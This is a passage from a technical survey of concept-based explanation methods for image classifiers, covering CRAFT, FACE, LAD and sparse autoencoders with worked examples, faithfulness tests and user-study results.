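Zhang and colleagues prefer the last feature map because many networks average each of its channels over all positions and then apply a linear layer, so each atom's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly. In the example, the channel averages are 1, 1 and 1.25. If the weights for "dog" are 1, 0.5 and −0.4 and there is no bias, the logit is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The ear atom has an average coefficient of 1 and a class weight of 1.5, so it contributes 1.5. The grass atom has an average coefficient of 1.25 and a class weight of −0.4, so it contributes −0.5. With real data there is also a residual, whose contribution can be calculated in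 the same way.

To test whether people could recognise the atoms, the researchers showed 157 participants a photograph with one atom highlighted and asked which of five atoms from the same class it was. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA; guessing would give 20%. NMF also clearly beat PCA on a second network and on bird photographs, but its lead over k-means was significant in only one of the three settings. The study did not test whether people could use an atom to predict the classifier's output, which is harder than recognising it.

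Fel and colleagues object that ICE would treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different atoms. The rearrangement does not cause this, because a row contains no information about its position. It could happen only if the network responded differently to grass in the two places.

### From crops to a dictionary

CRAFT starts with all the photographs the classifier assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because a dictionary learned only from correct decisions could miss the patterns behind the mistakes. It cuts these photographs into rectangular crops and enlarges each to the network's input size, without needing grey padding. Fel and colleagues argue that current networks can handle these crops because training commonly includes cropped images.

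Each crop then passes through the first part of the network. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages the resulting feature map over its positions, so a crop supplies one row of A, whereas in ICE every position supplies a row. NMF finds the U and W without negative entries that minimize

½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The researchers used 25 atoms in all their experiments. To explain a new photograph, CRAFT keeps W fixed and looks for the non-negative code that best rebuilds the photograph's activations.

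For the class "chain saw", the most important atoms seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of a chain saw, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate chain saws with people using them outdoors. This would help on typical photographs but could cause errors on a photograph of a saw on a shop shelf.

### Splitting an atom that mixes several patterns

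Some atoms are hard to interpret because their top crops have little in common. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the network's late layers, which give images of the same class similar activations and can blend distinct patterns. For such an atom, CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients, collects their activations from an earlier layer, and factorizes those. The user can repeat this with any of the new atoms.

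The researchers tested these sub-atoms with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers. Participants first looked for an intruder among five crops of the same class. Experts found it 70.2% of the time with the original atoms and 74.8% with the sub-atoms, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.18). The other volunteers found it 61.1% of the time with the atoms and 67.0% with the sub-atoms (p = 0.043). Participants then saw a crop and chose which of two sets of crops it fitted better. About 75% of experts and of other volunteers chose the sub-atom's set over that of the atom it came from.

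Splitting therefore makes atoms somewhat more coherent to people. But later layers may merge the patterns again, so the classifier may treat two sub-atoms identically. A separate test is needed to determine whether the distinction affects the decision.

### Scoring atoms with Sobol indices

CRAFT scores atoms by turning all of them down by random amounts, over and over, and recording how the output changes. For each atom j it draws a multiplier M_j between 0 and 1 and replaces the coefficient α_j with M_j α_j. It then rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network to get an output Y. The total Sobol index of atom j is

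S_j = E[Var(Y when only M_j varies)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that M_j causes while the other multipliers stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. The denominator is the variance when all the multipliers vary.

Suppose an ear atom contributes 3 to the logit for "dog", a muzzle atom 1 and a grass atom −1, so that Y = 3M₁ + M₂ − M₃. Each M is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The ear therefore contributes 9/12 to the variance of Y, the muzzle 1/12 and the grass 1/12, for a total of 11/12.

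| Atom | Contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3 | 9/11 = 82% |
| Muzzle | 1 | 1/11 = 9% |
| Grass | −1 | 1/11 = 9% |

The muzzle and the grass get the same index although one supports the label and the other counts against it. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so the ear, which contributes three times as much as the muzzle, has nine times its index. Before a linear layer, the exact contributions are therefore more informative and take less computation.

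Sobol indices are more useful at earlier layers, where atoms can have joint effects. In the earlier example of a score that is the product of two coefficients, 2 and 3, the output is Y = 6M₁M₂. Each atom has an index of 4/7, or 57%, and the two indices total more than 100% because each includes the joint effect. Fel and colleagues also prefer Sobol indices to scores based on derivatives, such as TCAV, because derivatives in large networks are noisy and become noisier further from the output.

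### Finding an atom in the photograph

CRAFT averages over the grid, so it can't get an atom's location directly from the grid as ICE can. To locate the atom, it applies an ordinary heatmap method to the coefficient α_j instead of the logit. The heatmap marks the pixels that affect the amount of that atom, and the crops show what the atom stands for.

Methods such as Grad-CAM depend on how α_j changes when the activations change slightly. This is difficult to calculate because the code is the result of a search and has no simple formula. The standard least-squares formula allows negative coefficients, so it can give the wrong derivatives. For example, with atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) and activations (1, 3), the formula gives the code (−2, 3), but the best code without negative coefficients is (0, 2). The first atom is therefore absent, and its coefficient stays at 0 when the activations change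 slightly. The least-squares formula would still give this coefficient derivatives of 1 and −1, and so produce a heatmap for an absent atom.

CRAFT uses implicit differentiation instead. For each atom in the best code, either a small change in its coefficient no longer reduces the error, or the coefficient is zero and only a negative value would reduce the error. Requiring these conditions to hold as the activations change gives a set of linear equations for the change in the code. In the example, the first atom's coefficient doesn't change, and the second's changes by half the sum of the two changes in activation. The chain rule then gives the derivatives of the coefficients with respect to the pixels. Heatmap methods that don't use derivatives can cover parts of the photograph and recompute the code each time.

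Fel and colleagues demonstrate this on the famous photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". CRAFT highlighted the ground with an atom for dirt and the spacesuit's legs with an atom for ski pants. They suggest that the network associated shovels with people in thick trousers clearing snow. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the legs but would have given no basis for this interpretation.

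These heatmaps have the same weaknesses as the method that produces them. They also show only where the coefficient comes from, so a user needs the atom's score as well.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To test the Sobol ranking, Fel and colleagues ran the removal and insertion tests on the atoms of a ResNet50V2 network, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs and five random seeds. The logit fell and recovered faster with Sobol indices than with TCAV scores. This was also true when they replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other factorizations.

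This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank atoms better than TCAV scores, but TCAV is a weak baseline when a linear layer follows. Moving towards an atom then changes the logit in the same direction for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The test compares rankings of the same set of atoms, so it doesn't show that CRAFT finds better atoms than ACE or ICE.

### Does CRAFT help people predict the classifier?

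Fel and colleagues used the test that had shown the limits of heatmaps. Each of its three sessions had five photographs for training and seven for testing. The usefulness score is the average accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by that of people who trained without them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The three tasks were telling huskies from wolves, classifying leaves, and telling kit foxes from red foxes.

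| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last husky session, people trained with CRAFT correctly predicted the classifier's output 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT had only a small lead over the best heatmap methods, which scored 1.13. On foxes, where the classifier's mistakes are harder to understand, CRAFT's explanations seemed to make people's predictions worse.

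The groups were small, with 22 to 32 people per task for CRAFT. The new participants saw only CRAFT or ACE, and the figures for Grad-CAM and for no explanation match those of the earlier heatmap study. Differences between the two sets of participants could therefore explain part of CRAFT's lead over heatmaps.

A later study, *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same benefit. It retested ACE and CRAFT in an experiment with 465 participants. CRAFT scored 0.89 on huskies and wolves, 1.00 on otters and beavers, and 0.92 on foxes, so it did no better than no explanation on any of the three. The study's own method, also called VisionLogic, scored 1.25, 1.10 and 0.98. It uses single units of the network instead of a learned dictionary, and finds the region a unit depends on by blurring parts of the photograph until the unit switches off.

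The later study differs from the earlier one because Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets, replaced the leaves with otters and beavers, and recruited people from a different platform. Each team also found that its own method worked best. But both studies included huskies and wolves, and the fall from 1.53 to 0.89 is too large to dismiss. It therefore remains uncertain whether CRAFT helps people, even with the simple shortcut where its benefit had seemed clearest.

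### When the rebuilt activations change the decision

Even a small reconstruction error can change the classifier's decision. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested this on photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. Using CRAFT's reconstructed activations, the network still recognised only 40% of the photographs of trains. An explanation of the reconstructed activations would therefore often describe a different decision from the one the network originally made.

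Their method, FACE, adds a second term to CRAFT's objective:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q)

Here p contains the classifier's class probabilities for the original activations, and q contains those for the rebuilt ones. The KL divergence is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. FACE preserved the decision for every class in the same test, but its average reconstruction error was higher than ICE's on all three photograph collections. With the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, for example, the error was 0.497 for FACE and 0.296 for ICE.

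Bhusal and colleagues also compared all four methods on 10,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They measured accuracy instead of the logit, and calculated the deletion score so that higher is better.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 |

The deletion score favours FACE for a reason unrelated to how it ranks the atoms. The score measures how far accuracy falls from its level after reconstruction. If reconstruction has already reduced accuracy to 40%, removing atoms can lower it by at most 40 percentage points, however well the method ranks them. The score therefore depends partly on how well each method preserves the decision, which was already measured.

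FACE can also give a different explanation from CRAFT. For a rabbit, CRAFT's top atom showed the head, while FACE's showed the fur on the body. FACE's developers consider its explanation more faithful, but matching the classifier's output doesn't prove that the classifier uses FACE's atoms. The developers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether people understand the atoms.

### The number of atoms and the starting point

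Too few atoms force different patterns to share one, and too many can split a recognisable part into near-duplicates. Bhusal and colleagues varied the number of atoms in FACE from 5 to 50. On ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection, FACE's insertion and deletion scores improved sharply up to 25 atoms and little after that. This supports CRAFT's choice of 25, although the test used FACE's atoms and did not measure whether people could interpret them.

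Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF isn't guaranteed to have a unique solution, but report that their deletion and insertion results varied little between runs. Those results could stay the same even if the atoms changed. In one test of FACE on golf photographs, replacing a random starting point with a calculated one raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92, and raised the similarity between dictionaries learned from different subsets of the data from 0.64 to 0.84. The starting point can therefore matter more than the difference between CRAFT and FACE, at least for some classes.

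### Crops without their surroundings

FACE uses crops of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging such a crop for a network that takes images 224 pixels wide magnifies its contents 3.5 times, which may change how the network responds to them. Training on crops makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Users can check for this by testing how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations of whole photographs.

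Bhusal and colleagues found that crops larger than 60 pixels gave better scores, but larger crops make it harder to see which detail an atom represents. In *FaCT* (2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues criticise using one fixed crop size for all atoms. Their own atoms, learned without crops, ranged from one for a small bicycle helmet to one for a wooden texture spread over much of the picture.

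CRAFT loses the arrangement of parts more completely, because it treats the crops as an unordered collection and averages over the positions within each crop. The classifier may lose some of this information too. If it averages its last feature map before a linear layer, that layer can use the arrangement only where earlier layers have encoded it in the activations.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested how much the arrangement matters by placing pieces from a class's four most important clusters at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, Inception-V3 still recognised more than 80% of these jumbled images. Zebra stripes, for example, were enough for it to predict "zebra". For such classes, a list of atoms may omit little that the network uses. But the network recognised far fewer of the images for many other classes, where it may have depended on the arrangement or something else the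 pieces lacked.

### Separate dictionaries and negative activations

Like PIQ, CRAFT has separate atoms for each class, so it is poorly suited to explaining why a classifier confused two classes. FaCT uses one dictionary for all classes and builds a network whose logits are exact sums of the atoms' contributions. When this network mistook basketball for volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could see that the atoms for balls and jerseys supported both labels, while other atoms supported only one.

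They also found that removing atoms in order of these exact contributions lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their Sobol indices. FaCT's design makes exact contributions available, so the result doesn't show that Sobol indices fail on ordinary networks. Part of the difference may arise because Sobol indices have no sign. An atom that counts against the class can therefore rank high and be removed early, which raises the logit.

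CRAFT also requires activations that are never negative. Networks with ReLU steps meet this condition, but many vision transformers, a newer type of image network, use a different step that allows some negative values. Setting those values to zero before the factorization would discard information that the classifier may use. FACE has the same restriction, and Bhusal and colleagues say extending it to transformers is not straightforward. VisionLogic avoids the problem by treating a unit's positive and negative activations as separate features, which works for single units but doesn't provide a dictionary.

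## Choosing the factorization, scoring the atoms and naming them

ACE clusters activations, ICE and CRAFT factorize them with NMF, and each method has its own way of scoring atoms. The 2023 framework by Fel and colleagues separates extraction from scoring. Any way of extracting atoms can be combined with any way of scoring them, so researchers can compare each step by itself. Neither step names the atoms, so Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method from July 2026, starts with a list of names and looks for an atom to fit each one.

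### One objective with different constraints

All the extraction methods minimize the same error:

‖A − UDᵀ‖²

Each row of A holds the hidden activations of one photograph, crop or position, and the matching row of U is its code. The columns of D, which CRAFT calls W, are the atoms. The methods differ in what they allow:

- k-means, used in ACE, allows one coefficient of 1 in each row of U and sets the rest to 0.
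- PCA requires the atoms to have length 1 and be at right angles.
- NMF, used in ICE and CRAFT, allows no negative entries in U or D.
- A sparse autoencoder computes U with a network and limits the number of non-zero coefficients.

Clustering fits this scheme because, if a code can select only one atom, the best atom for a group of rows is their average, which is the cluster centre. This restriction can hide the fact that a position contains two concepts. In the previous section's example, the four positions had activations (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 2), and NMF rebuilt them exactly from an ear atom and a grass atom. With two clusters, k-means finds the centres (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 2.5). The last position contains both ear and grass, but it gets the same code as the third, which contains only grass.

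The constraints also determine how well each method can reconstruct the activations. PCA can always reconstruct them best, and NMF can do at least as well as k-means because every k-means solution satisfies NMF's constraints. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the k-means centroids, which are averages of those activations, aren't negative either.

### How the three factorizations compare

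Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the last hidden layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of the 16,000 were presumably crops. Each cell gives the results for the three networks in the order listed above.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
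| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60, 0.54, 0.73 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.75 |
| Share of zeros in the code | 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.44, 0.64 |
| Instability of the atoms (lower is better) | 0.41, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.16 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.47, 0.17, 0.24 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.21, 0.24 |
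| Implausibility (lower is better) | 2.44, 0.36, 0.16 | 1.76, 0.29, 0.15 | 1.98, 0.29, 0.15 |

To measure instability, the researchers learned dictionaries from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched their atoms and calculated how much the atoms' directions differed. The fourth row shows how the rebuilt activations as a group compare with the originals. The last row shows how far each rebuilt example is from the nearest real one.

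PCA has the lowest reconstruction error, but it uses every atom for every image, and its atoms change most from one subset to another. It also captures variation, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every photograph of the class. k-means is the sparsest and most stable but loses the most information. NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 above PCA's, and its atoms change less than half as much from subset to subset.

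Fel and colleagues reasonably consider NMF the best compromise, but other users may weigh the measures differently. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) compares the same three methods on another classifier and chooses k-means, which preserved slightly more accuracy than NMF (99.36% against 99.25%) and had a lower distance between distributions (0.32 against NMF's 0.83). Neither comparison measured whether people recognise the atoms. ICE's user study did, and it found a clear advantage for NMF over PCA but not over k-means.

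For networks whose activations can be negative, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) replaces NMF with variants such as semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the atoms contain negative numbers.

All the reconstruction errors are large. If relative error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activations, as the name suggests, NMF's error of 0.57 on ResNet50 means that it leaves out about a third (0.57²) of the energy in the activations.

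### Treating atoms as input features

Once a method replaces the activations with their reconstruction, the rest of the network depends only on the code, so any method that scores pixels can score atoms instead. Fel and colleagues show that the TCAV scores in ACE and ICE are based on the gradient, the change in the output per unit change in a coefficient. CRAFT's Sobol indices come from another pixel method. The researchers adapt seven more, including integrated gradients, simple removal, and the gradient multiplied by the coefficient.

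Several of these methods agree exactly under four assumptions:

- the atoms describe the layer whose activations go straight into a linear output,
- the score explains a logit, not a probability,
- removing an atom means setting its coefficient to zero,
- the calculation uses the rebuilt activations and ignores the residual.

With class weights w and bias b, the logit is y = b + u₁(w·d₁) + … + u_K(w·d_K), where u_j is the coefficient of atom d_j. Removal and gradient times coefficient then give

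y(u) − y(u with u_j = 0) = u_j (w·d_j)

u_j × ∂y/∂u_j = u_j (w·d_j)

Integrated gradients gives the same score because the gradient is constant between zero and the actual code. The paper's derivation has an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. RISE randomly weakens atoms and averages the output over the trials in which atom j stays at full strength. Its score is half the contribution plus a constant, so it gives the same ranking.

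Fel and colleagues prove that this order gives the best possible deletion and insertion curves. Removing n atoms lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so the drop is greatest when those contributions are the n largest. These scores also do perfectly on a third test, which removes random groups of atoms and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of the removed atoms' scores.

The gradient alone does not reflect how much of an atom is present. In the street recording, the gradient is 2 for the whine and 1.5 for the bark, although the bark contributes 3 to the logit and the whine only 1. Removing atoms in order of gradient therefore starts with the whine, which lowers the logit only from 3 to 2, whereas removing the bark would lower it to 0. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added, cannot rank the atoms here because the gradient of a linear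 function is constant and every atom scores zero.

The theorem covers only the ranking of the atoms, and even a meaningless dictionary has a best ranking. Under these assumptions the score and the deletion test are the same calculation, so the test can't reveal a wrong dictionary. The theorem also ignores the residual, which matters more when the class weights are large, as Bhusal and colleagues point out. With a linear output, a user can add the residual's contribution as one more term, w·(a − Du), where a is the vector of original activations.

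A logit also includes evidence that the class shares with other classes. If a muzzle atom adds 2 to the logits of both "husky" and "wolf", it has a high score for "husky" but does nothing to separate the two. A user can explain why the classifier predicted one over the other by applying the same formula to the difference between their logits.

### What changes at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the remaining computation is no longer linear, and the scores can disagree. For example, suppose the output is max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 3), which is zero unless the two atoms' coefficients sum to more than 3. If both coefficients are 2, the output is 1. Removing either atom lowers it to 0, so each has a removal score of 1. The gradient with respect to each coefficient is 1, so gradient times coefficient gives each atom 2. Integrated gradients gives each atom 0.5, because the output rises only in the last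 quarter of the path from zero, and it is the only one of the three methods whose scores sum to the output.

Fel and colleagues tested eight scoring methods at four depths of ResNet50. On average, results on the deletion, insertion and correlation tests all improved closer to the output. Extraction results were also best at the last block, so they recommend applying NMF there and scoring the atoms with integrated gradients.

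This is good advice for explaining which atoms add to a logit. However, some of the improvement follows by construction, because the scores become exact where the tests become linear. Atoms can also become less informative near the output. In FLINT, attributes taken from the last block only repeated the class labels. Explaining how the network recognises an ear may require an earlier layer, where the scores depend on the chosen rule.

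Scores for individual images can also show that a network reaches the same label in different ways. Fel and colleagues grouped images by their most important atom, then measured each group's share of the images and the network's accuracy on it. For "lemon", an atom for peel texture was the most important in 90% of the images. When the most important atom was one for a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The peel atom also helped explain why the network called an orange a lemon. But "peel texture" is the researchers' own description of a set of crops. With 25 atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, someone would have to describe 25,000 sets.

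### Starting with the names

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces LAD, which fixes the names before it learns the atoms. LAD has four steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes 25 visual phrases of two or three words for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats. Filters remove generic phrases, the class name and near-duplicates.
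2. LAD locates each phrase with CLIP, a model trained to give photographs and their captions similar lists of numbers. It draws a small red circle at each point of a grid, usually 7 by 7, and measures how well each circled photograph matches "a photo of pointy ears". The results form a table S, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase.
3. It uses S as the code and learns only the atoms, by solving

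minimize ½‖A − SDᵀ‖², with no negative entries in D

4. To explain a new photograph, it keeps the atoms and calculates a new non-negative code from the classifier's activations.

The third step can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as NMF can, because only one of the two tables is unknown. It took 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. The preparation takes longer, about 15 seconds for the phrases and 6.5 for the CLIP maps, but is needed only once per class.

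A small example shows how atoms get their names. Suppose an ear at one position has activations (2, 0) and grass at another has (0, 2). Most of the photograph stays the same when the red circle moves, so the similarities may differ only slightly. Suppose "pointy ears" scores 0.26 at the ear and 0.24 at the grass, and "green lawn" scores the reverse. The best atoms are then (4.15, 0) for "pointy ears" and (0, 4.15) for "green lawn". With S as the code, these atoms rebuild the ear's activations badly, as (1.08, 1.00). The new code from the fourth step uses 0.48 of the first atom and none of the second, which rebuilds the ear's activations exactly.

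So CLIP influences which atoms LAD learns but not how much of each LAD finds in a new photograph. Akash and colleagues regard this as a strength because the classifier's activations determine which phrases matter in the end. But LAD has no step for checking that an atom still matches its phrase. In the example, a difference of 0.02 determined which atom got which name.

### Faithfulness results

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with the three NMF methods on 500 ImageNet classes, 364 scene classes from Places365, and two medical datasets. Each cell gives the insertion score followed by the deletion score, and higher is better for both.

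| Images | LAD | FACE | CRAFT | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.973, 0.902 | 0.952, 0.939 | 0.918, 0.808 | 0.907, 0.545 |
| Scenes | 0.972, 0.880 | 0.925, 0.919 | 0.868, 0.828 | 0.887, 0.631 |
| Retinas | 0.980, 0.954 | 0.980, 0.863 | 0.980, 0.850 | 0.980, 0.455 |
| Skin lesions | 0.980, 0.418 | 0.790, 0.254 | 0.940, 0.366 | not reported |

On photographs, LAD scores best on insertion and FACE scores best on deletion. This is a respectable result for LAD, because FACE trains on the classifier's output and can use any direction in activation space, whether or not a phrase describes it.

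On MobileNetV3, a small network, LAD had a deletion score of 0.946 against 0.804 for CRAFT. But CRAFT's reconstruction preserved only 83.9% of the predictions, which limited its score. Relative to that limit, the two methods did about equally well.

The researchers also replaced the fixed table S with a learned one, which turns LAD into ordinary NMF on positions. On ImageNet, the insertion score fell from 0.973 to 0.942 and the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards atoms that matter to the classifier. The experiment shows that fixing S changes the atoms, but not whether the change comes from the words or from using a fixed table. A control with phrases from an unrelated class, or with the CLIP maps shuffled between photographs, would have separated the two effects.

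A dictionary can also score high on both the insertion and deletion tests if a single atom reconstructs nearly everything the classifier needs. Inserting that atom restores the prediction, and deleting it destroys the prediction. But the atom might represent little more than the class label, such as "cat", whatever phrase is used to name it.

### Are the names right?

The faithfulness scores don't measure whether the phrases describe their atoms correctly. Shuffling the 25 phrases among the atoms after training would leave every insertion and deletion score unchanged, because the calculations don't use the phrases.

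Akash and colleagues support the names with pictures. The atom named "maple neck" marked the neck on several electric guitars, while FACE's top atom marked different parts on different guitars. In a diseased retina, the atom named "drusen-like structures" marked the yellow deposits that doctors look for. They did not ask people to rate the names, and they did not measure the names' accuracy.

In one reported failure, on skin lesions, the named regions mostly formed a ring around the lesion and missed the interior, where much of the diagnostic evidence is. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. Deletion scored only 0.02 on the transformer, partly because that network computes its classification from a separate list of activations that the test left intact. The filters also let through phrases,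 such as "cold blooded", for things no photograph can show.

The percentage LAD displays beside each name also needs care, because it is the atom's share of the reconstruction, which can differ from its contribution to the logit. LAD calculates it from the size of the atom's coefficients and the atom's length. In the ear-and-grass example from the previous section, grass would get 51% and the ear 49%, although the ear contributed 1.5 to the logit for "dog" and grass contributed −0.5. The convolutional networks in these experiments average their last feature map before a linear layer, so LAD could display the exact contributions instead.

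Other researchers have tested names more directly. *CFM* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each named concept is present in a photograph, and its names did better than randomly drawn ones by 42.8 percentage points. *DisParQ* (2026) takes regions that people have labelled and checks whether the generated name leads back to the right label. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) also includes a random-word baseline. Any of these checks would work for LAD. They would test whether the name describes what is in the picture, but a removal test would still have to show that the classifier uses that feature. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which covers text classifiers, keeps the two tests separate for this reason and warns that generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak.

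### Evidence that nobody thought to name

A language model asked to describe wolves will probably suggest fur, ears and perhaps snow. LAD's vocabularies include backgrounds, such as "crowd in the background" for basketball. But because the language model works from the class name, it is unlikely to suggest a watermark, a hospital's tag on an X-ray, or the type of scanner.

LAD may then give the missing feature a wrong name. If we replace the grass in the two-position example with a watermark and "green lawn" with "grey fur", keeping all the numbers the same, LAD learns the same atom, (0, 4.15), but calls it "grey fur". The reconstruction is still exact, so checking the residual wouldn't reveal the mistake. Removing the atom also lowers the logit if the classifier relies on the watermark. A user would therefore see a faithful atom with a reassuring but wrong name.

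Akash and colleagues did not test LAD on a classifier with a planted shortcut. The closest evidence concerns TCAV, which also scores concepts from a supplied list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with a planted signal: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that adding the signal to other images switched the network's prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time.

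When the list included the tag or the stripes, TCAV's scores showed that the network relied on them. TCAV missed the blur even when blur was on the list. When the list contained only legitimate concepts, the researchers found no significant difference between the scores for a network with a shortcut and those for a normal one, so the scores would not have warned the user.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations. With TCAV, it was 2 among people who had been told about possible shortcuts and 3 among those who had not, so TCAV helped more when people already knew to look for a shortcut.

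Concept bottleneck models predict a list of named concepts and then use them to predict the class. An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) suggests that the numbers attached to these concepts can also encode a feature missing from the list. The experiment used artificial pictures of robots, and the list left out the robots' foot shape, which mattered for the class. One model still encoded foot shape in the numbers for its listed concepts. It made little use of this information on new types of robot, but someone reading only the concept names would not have known it was there.

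A larger vocabulary reduces the risk. According to *SCoCCA* (2026), SpLiCE uses the 15,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, instead of a short list for each class. Another option is to give unlisted information its own path to the output. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) notes that this can recover lost accuracy, but people can't interpret what passes along an unrestricted path.

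One can also learn the atoms first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) learns atoms from CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder and gives each the closest of 20,000 common English words. An atom for a watermark can then exist even if no word fits it, and a low similarity between an atom and its word is a sign that the name is doubtful. In the paper's user study, people found atoms with lower similarity less consistent. However, this matching works because CLIP represents images and words in the same space, which an ordinary classifier does not.

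An atom can be correctly named and still be a shortcut. For example, "snow" may be the right name for an atom that a wolf classifier should not be using. For this reason, *AnyBottle* (2026) recommends that a person who knows the subject review the names.

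## Sparse autoencoders: very large dictionaries for sound, heart signals and images

A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands of atoms that all classes share, whereas CRAFT learns 25 for each class. SAEs also work with negative activations, which CRAFT cannot use, and unlike LAD they don't require anyone to list the concepts beforehand. But nobody can inspect thousands of atoms by hand, and researchers disagree about how well the atoms reflect what the network has learned.

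### Encoder, selection and decoder

An SAE learns from lists of activations, one for each small piece of an input, such as a short frame of sound or a square patch of a photograph. These pieces are called tokens. For the activations x of one token, the SAE computes

z = select(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E has one row per atom, so it gives every atom a score. The selection step sets most scores to zero, and the remaining ones form the code z. The decoder D is the dictionary, with one atom in each column, and b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

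SAEs differ mainly in the selection step. The simplest version replaces negative scores with zero and adds the penalty from sparse coding to the loss. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each token, and BatchTopK keeps k per token on average over a batch. Suppose k is 1 and a batch has two tokens, the first with scores 3, 1.2 and 0.4 and the second with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. TopK keeps 3 for the first token and 0.9 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the two largest scores in the batch, 3 and 1.2, so the first token gets two atoms and the second gets none.

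An atom that never passes the selection gets no gradient and stays unused, or "dead". A common remedy is to add a second term to the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − x̂_aux‖²

Here x̂_aux is an attempt by the least-used atoms to rebuild the residual, which gives them a gradient to learn from.

### What changes compared with NMF and direct search

A standard SAE has non-negative coefficients, as NMF does, but its atoms can contain negative numbers. One atom can therefore cancel part of another, which cannot happen in NMF, so the SAE has to rely on sparsity to produce separate parts.

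SAEs also scale much better, because they train on one small batch of data at a time. *Archetypal SAE* reports training runs of 50 passes through ImageNet, with over 250 million image patches per pass. On DINOv2, an image transformer trained without labels, a TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 67.4% for Semi-NMF at the same sparsity.

Ordinary sparse coding searches for the best code for each input separately. An SAE's encoder produces the code in one step, which is fast but may miss the best one. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with an SAE that allows negative coefficients. Two training runs learned nearly the same dictionary. They then measured the overlap between the two runs' codes, defined as the number of atoms active in both divided by the number active in either.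 The overlap was 0.91 when a search algorithm computed the codes from these dictionaries, but 0.49 when the SAEs' own encoders did. On real activations, the search did not help. For a standard TopK SAE on DINOv2, it lowered the overlap from 0.52 to 0.32.

### From activations to a decision

SAE training uses neither class labels nor logits, so the learned dictionary describes the network's activations but doesn't explain any decision by itself. Many of the networks that researchers study with SAEs have no classes, because they learned general-purpose representations of sound, heart signals or images.

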